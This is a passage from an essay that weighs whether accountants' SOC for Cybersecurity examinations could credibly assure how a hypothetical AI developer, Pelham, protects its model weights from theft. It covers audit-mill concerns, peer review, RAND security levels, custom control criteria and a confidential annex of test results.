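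Pelham also doesn't have to name the attacker it is trying to stop. If it chose to, a favorable opinion on the controls would mean more. But the accountant would have a harder job, because "we stop criminal groups" is much more difficult to examine than "we remove former employees' access within a day".

The SOC for Cybersecurity report doesn't show the practitioner's tests. The public can't see the tests in a SOC 2 report either, but customers with access to one lose information if Pelham offers them only the public report. They can't tell whether the practitioner tried to send a large file out of the research network or only read the policy that forbids it. For the released model, those customers are better off with SOC 2.

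Materiality is a subtler problem because it depends on the decisions of the report's intended readers, such as investors and business partners. Suppose that in 2025 Pelham held two reviews, instead of four, of its list of people who can read the weights. An investor worried about revenue might not care. The people who would suffer if a stolen model helped someone build a weapon would care a great deal, but most of them don't own Pelham's shares or buy its products, so the report can influence few of their decisions.

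Pelham's investors would care about a theft that gave its main product to a competitor, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. But even in an examination limited to weights, a practitioner who thought mainly of investors might accept more risk than the public would.

Finally, few practitioners may have the right skills. The Center for Audit Quality (2017) noted that some leading security consultancies are accounting firms, which is reassuring for ordinary corporate networks, but protecting weights on a large AI cluster is a narrower specialty. The people who know it best probably work for developers, cloud providers or governments, so an accounting firm would have to hire or borrow them. SOC 2 auditors often lack this skill too, but examining the API rarely requires as much of it.

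### Who would examine Pelham?

In 2026, accountants were openly worried about the quality of the work behind SOC 2 opinions. Dozens of vendors now sell software that collects evidence for the examination, and some refer their clients to a network of accounting firms. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said you could compare any five reports from certain firms and find them identical apart from the client's logo. Accountants in a hurry may also rely too heavily on asking questions and accepting the answers.

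O'Brien and the other critics quoted there sit on the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, so they know the work well, but they also compete with the cheaper firms. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and Sean Linton, the group's chair, agreed that the tools had encouraged firms to modernize.

A more serious allegation concerns Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes a whistleblower investigation that accused Delve of producing fraudulent audit reports and inventing evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of the account. The article says such conduct is probably unusual, but that nobody can tell how common it is. It also advises readers to be curious when dozens of organizations all report zero incidents, which would be good advice for anyone reading the first dozen SOC for Cybersecurity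 reports from AI developers.

In *Rubber-Stamp Audits*, Kelly (2026) told readers of the internal auditors' magazine that boards must question "SOC audit mills" that sell cheap, easy assurance. The *Journal of Accountancy* podcast *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* also covered why a SOC 2 report isn't a certification, which many buyers seem to miss.

The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a selection of its work. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), published in May, lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. A firm that examines a complicated company in very few hours would need to justify doing so.

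Under the new guidance, inspecting one SOC 2 file is also often not enough for a peer review, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When the risk seems high, the reviewer may choose about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning they materially breach professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work.

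Starting in June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases, an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusion. These steps are sensible, but they happen after a report is issued, when customers may already have relied on a bad one.

There are many firms to supervise. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, reports that the compliance-software vendor Secureframe searched 24,041 peer-review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations. Secureframe has a commercial interest in the subject, and a count of firms does not measure their quality.

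For now, a SOC for Cybersecurity examination would probably avoid the worst of the mass production seen with SOC 2. Too few companies buy the report for a vendor to build a business on it, and nobody has a stack of old ones to copy. Pelham would probably hire a large firm with a reputation to protect, and that firm would know that rivals and journalists might read the result.

The rarity of these examinations also has drawbacks. An accountant doing one for the first time might lean on the AICPA's illustration for XYZ Manufacturing, whose risks have little in common with Pelham's. If the accountant's firm has issued only one such report, a peer reviewer can't compare it with others from the firm. The Journal describes the extra scrutiny only for SOC 2 work, so a single SOC for Cybersecurity engagement might not receive it.

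As with SOC 2, Pelham would choose the accountant and pay the fee. The accountant might collect evidence from Pelham's systems with the same software that SOC 2 auditors use. This report is a niche service now, as SOC reports once were, but if governments or investors began to expect it from every AI developer, vendors would have a reason to sell a fast and cheap version.

### Can Pelham fix the weaknesses?

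Much of what is wrong with Pelham's report comes from choices that Pelham made, and the AICPA's rules leave room for better ones. The easiest improvement is to publish a more specific objective, tied to one of RAND's security levels:

> We prevent anyone outside our approved list from obtaining a usable copy of an unreleased model's weights. This includes the kind of attackers RAND describes at SL3.

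SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. A reader could compare this objective with a competitor's, or ask why Pelham wasn't aiming for SL4, which covers routine operations by leading state agencies. But the word "usable" would let Pelham argue that the March copying didn't defeat the objective, because 15% of a checkpoint probably isn't usable. Unless Pelham also had an objective about detecting and stopping partial copying, a more ambitious security target could lead to less disclosure.

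The accountant would also need evidence that the controls could defeat an SL3 attacker. Suppose Pelham hired four people to attack its systems for two weeks, or eight person-weeks. RAND's SL3 attacker has ten people and several months, which is about 170 person-weeks if "several" means four, so the test would represent less than 5% of that effort. At SL4, with 100 people working for a year, it would represent about 0.15%. If the four testers failed to steal the weights, this would be weak evidence that the controls could stop an SL3 attacker and almost no evidence that they could stop an SL4 attacker.

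A careful practitioner would probably want Pelham to make a narrower claim, for instance that it had implemented a published list of measures meant for SL3. An accountant can test whether Pelham did everything on the list. Security researchers would have to judge whether those measures would stop a criminal syndicate, and RAND's own lists are preliminary. A report could be useful without showing that the measures would stop such a group, as long as readers don't assume that it does.

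This leads to added control criteria, which the AICPA permits if they are suitable. Pelham could keep the Trust Services Criteria and add a few of its own:

- Pelham keeps a register of every place that holds weights and compares it each month with an automated search of its storage.
- Nobody has standing permission to read weight files. Two people approve each request, and the permission expires within eight hours.
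- Pelham limits the total amount of data that can leave each network that holds weights, and tests the limit every quarter.
- The hosting partner's staff cannot decrypt any drive they handle.

An accountant could test all of these without guessing what a spy might do. Suppose the register lists 46 places and the search finds 49. The extra three are two forgotten backups and a test server that a researcher set up before leaving the company. Under the Trust Services Criteria alone, the accountant might never have searched for them.

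If Pelham had capped outgoing transfers from the backup storage at ten megabits per second in March, the intruder would have had three gigabytes after 40 minutes instead of 300. But normal backups and restorations need a faster connection, so Pelham would have to allow exceptions, and the practitioner would have to test who can approve them.

If Pelham wrote its own criteria, the objection that management sets its own exam would still partly apply. Pelham would also have to publish the criteria, or the practitioner would restrict the report. A list shared by several developers would be better, because readers could compare the results. Judging by the AI topics that Umesh lists, the AICPA's current draft doesn't seem to include such a list, but anyone may propose one before comments close in January.

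Pelham's accountant could also bring in a specialist for skills they lack. The attestation standards allow this, but the accountant still signs the opinion and must understand the specialist's work well enough to evaluate it. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia because one organization may not have expertise in all three of AI, security and governance. At Pelham, the accountant might test approvals and employment records while security engineers examined the cluster and tried to get a file past the export limit.

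The specialists would need to be independent too, which may be hard in a small field. An engineer who designed Pelham's access system last year shouldn't examine it this year. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. That would help independence but shrink the pool of available specialists.

Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the team was competent. The AICPA's partner in certifying AI agents watched Sensiba carry out a real audit before fully accrediting the firm. Somebody could observe a firm's first examination of weight security in the same way. No organization appears to do this now, and an observer would need to understand the subject at least as well as the examiners.

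The last fix is a confidential annex with the tests and their results. Pelham could commission two reports on the same work, a public one without the tests and a restricted one with them, much as companies already pair SOC 3 with SOC 2. Regulators may already read SOC 2 reports, so showing them an auditor's tests isn't new.

Pelham's annex would show how the export limit performed, that management skipped two reviews of the access list, and that the storage search found three unregistered copies. A regulator could check whether the public description fairly reflected this evidence, and could compare the annex with those of other developers to see, for example, if one accountant had tested 60 approvals and another only ten.

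The annex would be valuable to attackers, because it would show which controls had failed and where. Pelham could reasonably object to emailing it to several governments. Brundage and colleagues mention a practice from other fields in which people read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Regulators' staff could do the same, but they would have to rely on their notes and couldn't easily compare companies.

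A regulator also needs the legal power and the staff to act on what it reads. If nobody at the agency can tell a serious failure from a trivial one, the annex will not make the public any safer. Pelham could volunteer the annex, but a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.
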